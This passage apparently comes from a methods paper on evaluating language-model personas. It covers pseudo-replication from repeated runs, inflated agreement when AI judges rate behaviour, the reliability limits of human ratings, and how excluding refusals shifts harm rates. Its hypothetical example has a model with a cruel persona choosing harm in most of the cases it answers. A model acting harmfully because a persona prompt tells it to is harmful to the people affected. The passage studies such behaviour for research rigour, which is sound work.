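Researchers may also mistakenly count repeated runs as separate respondents. Contreras ran each item 30 times on each of 25 models, which gives 750 sets of answers from only 25 respondents. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.20 for 25 respondents and 0.04 for 750. Treating every run as a respondent would therefore make a chance correlation of 0.15 look well established. Contreras avoided this by weighting the runs so that each model counted once. In a persona study, each character is one respondent, and further runs or wordings are repeated measurements of that character.

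Automatic judges can make self-reports and behaviour seem to agree more than they do. On a scale of how responsive and helpful a model is, self-reports correlated with language models' ratings of behaviour at 0.53, but with people's ratings at only 0.18. The difference was barely statistically significant in a single test and needs repeating. Still, it is a good reason to have people rate at least part of the output without seeing the persona prompt. Human ratings can also be too noisy. In Contreras's study, their reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, so even a perfect relationship would have produced correlations of only 0.55 to 0.78. Unless a study reports this ceiling, readers cannot tell whether the persona had no effect on behaviour or the behaviour was poorly measured.

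Excluding refusals from the analysis can change a result substantially. Suppose a model given a cruel persona faces 100 chances to do harm, refuses to answer 40 times and chooses harm in 54 of the other 60 cases. It chooses harm in 90 per cent of the cases it answers but only 54 per cent of all cases. The first figure measures how often the character does harm when the model plays it, and the second measures how often the prompt leads to harm overall, so a paper needs to report both.
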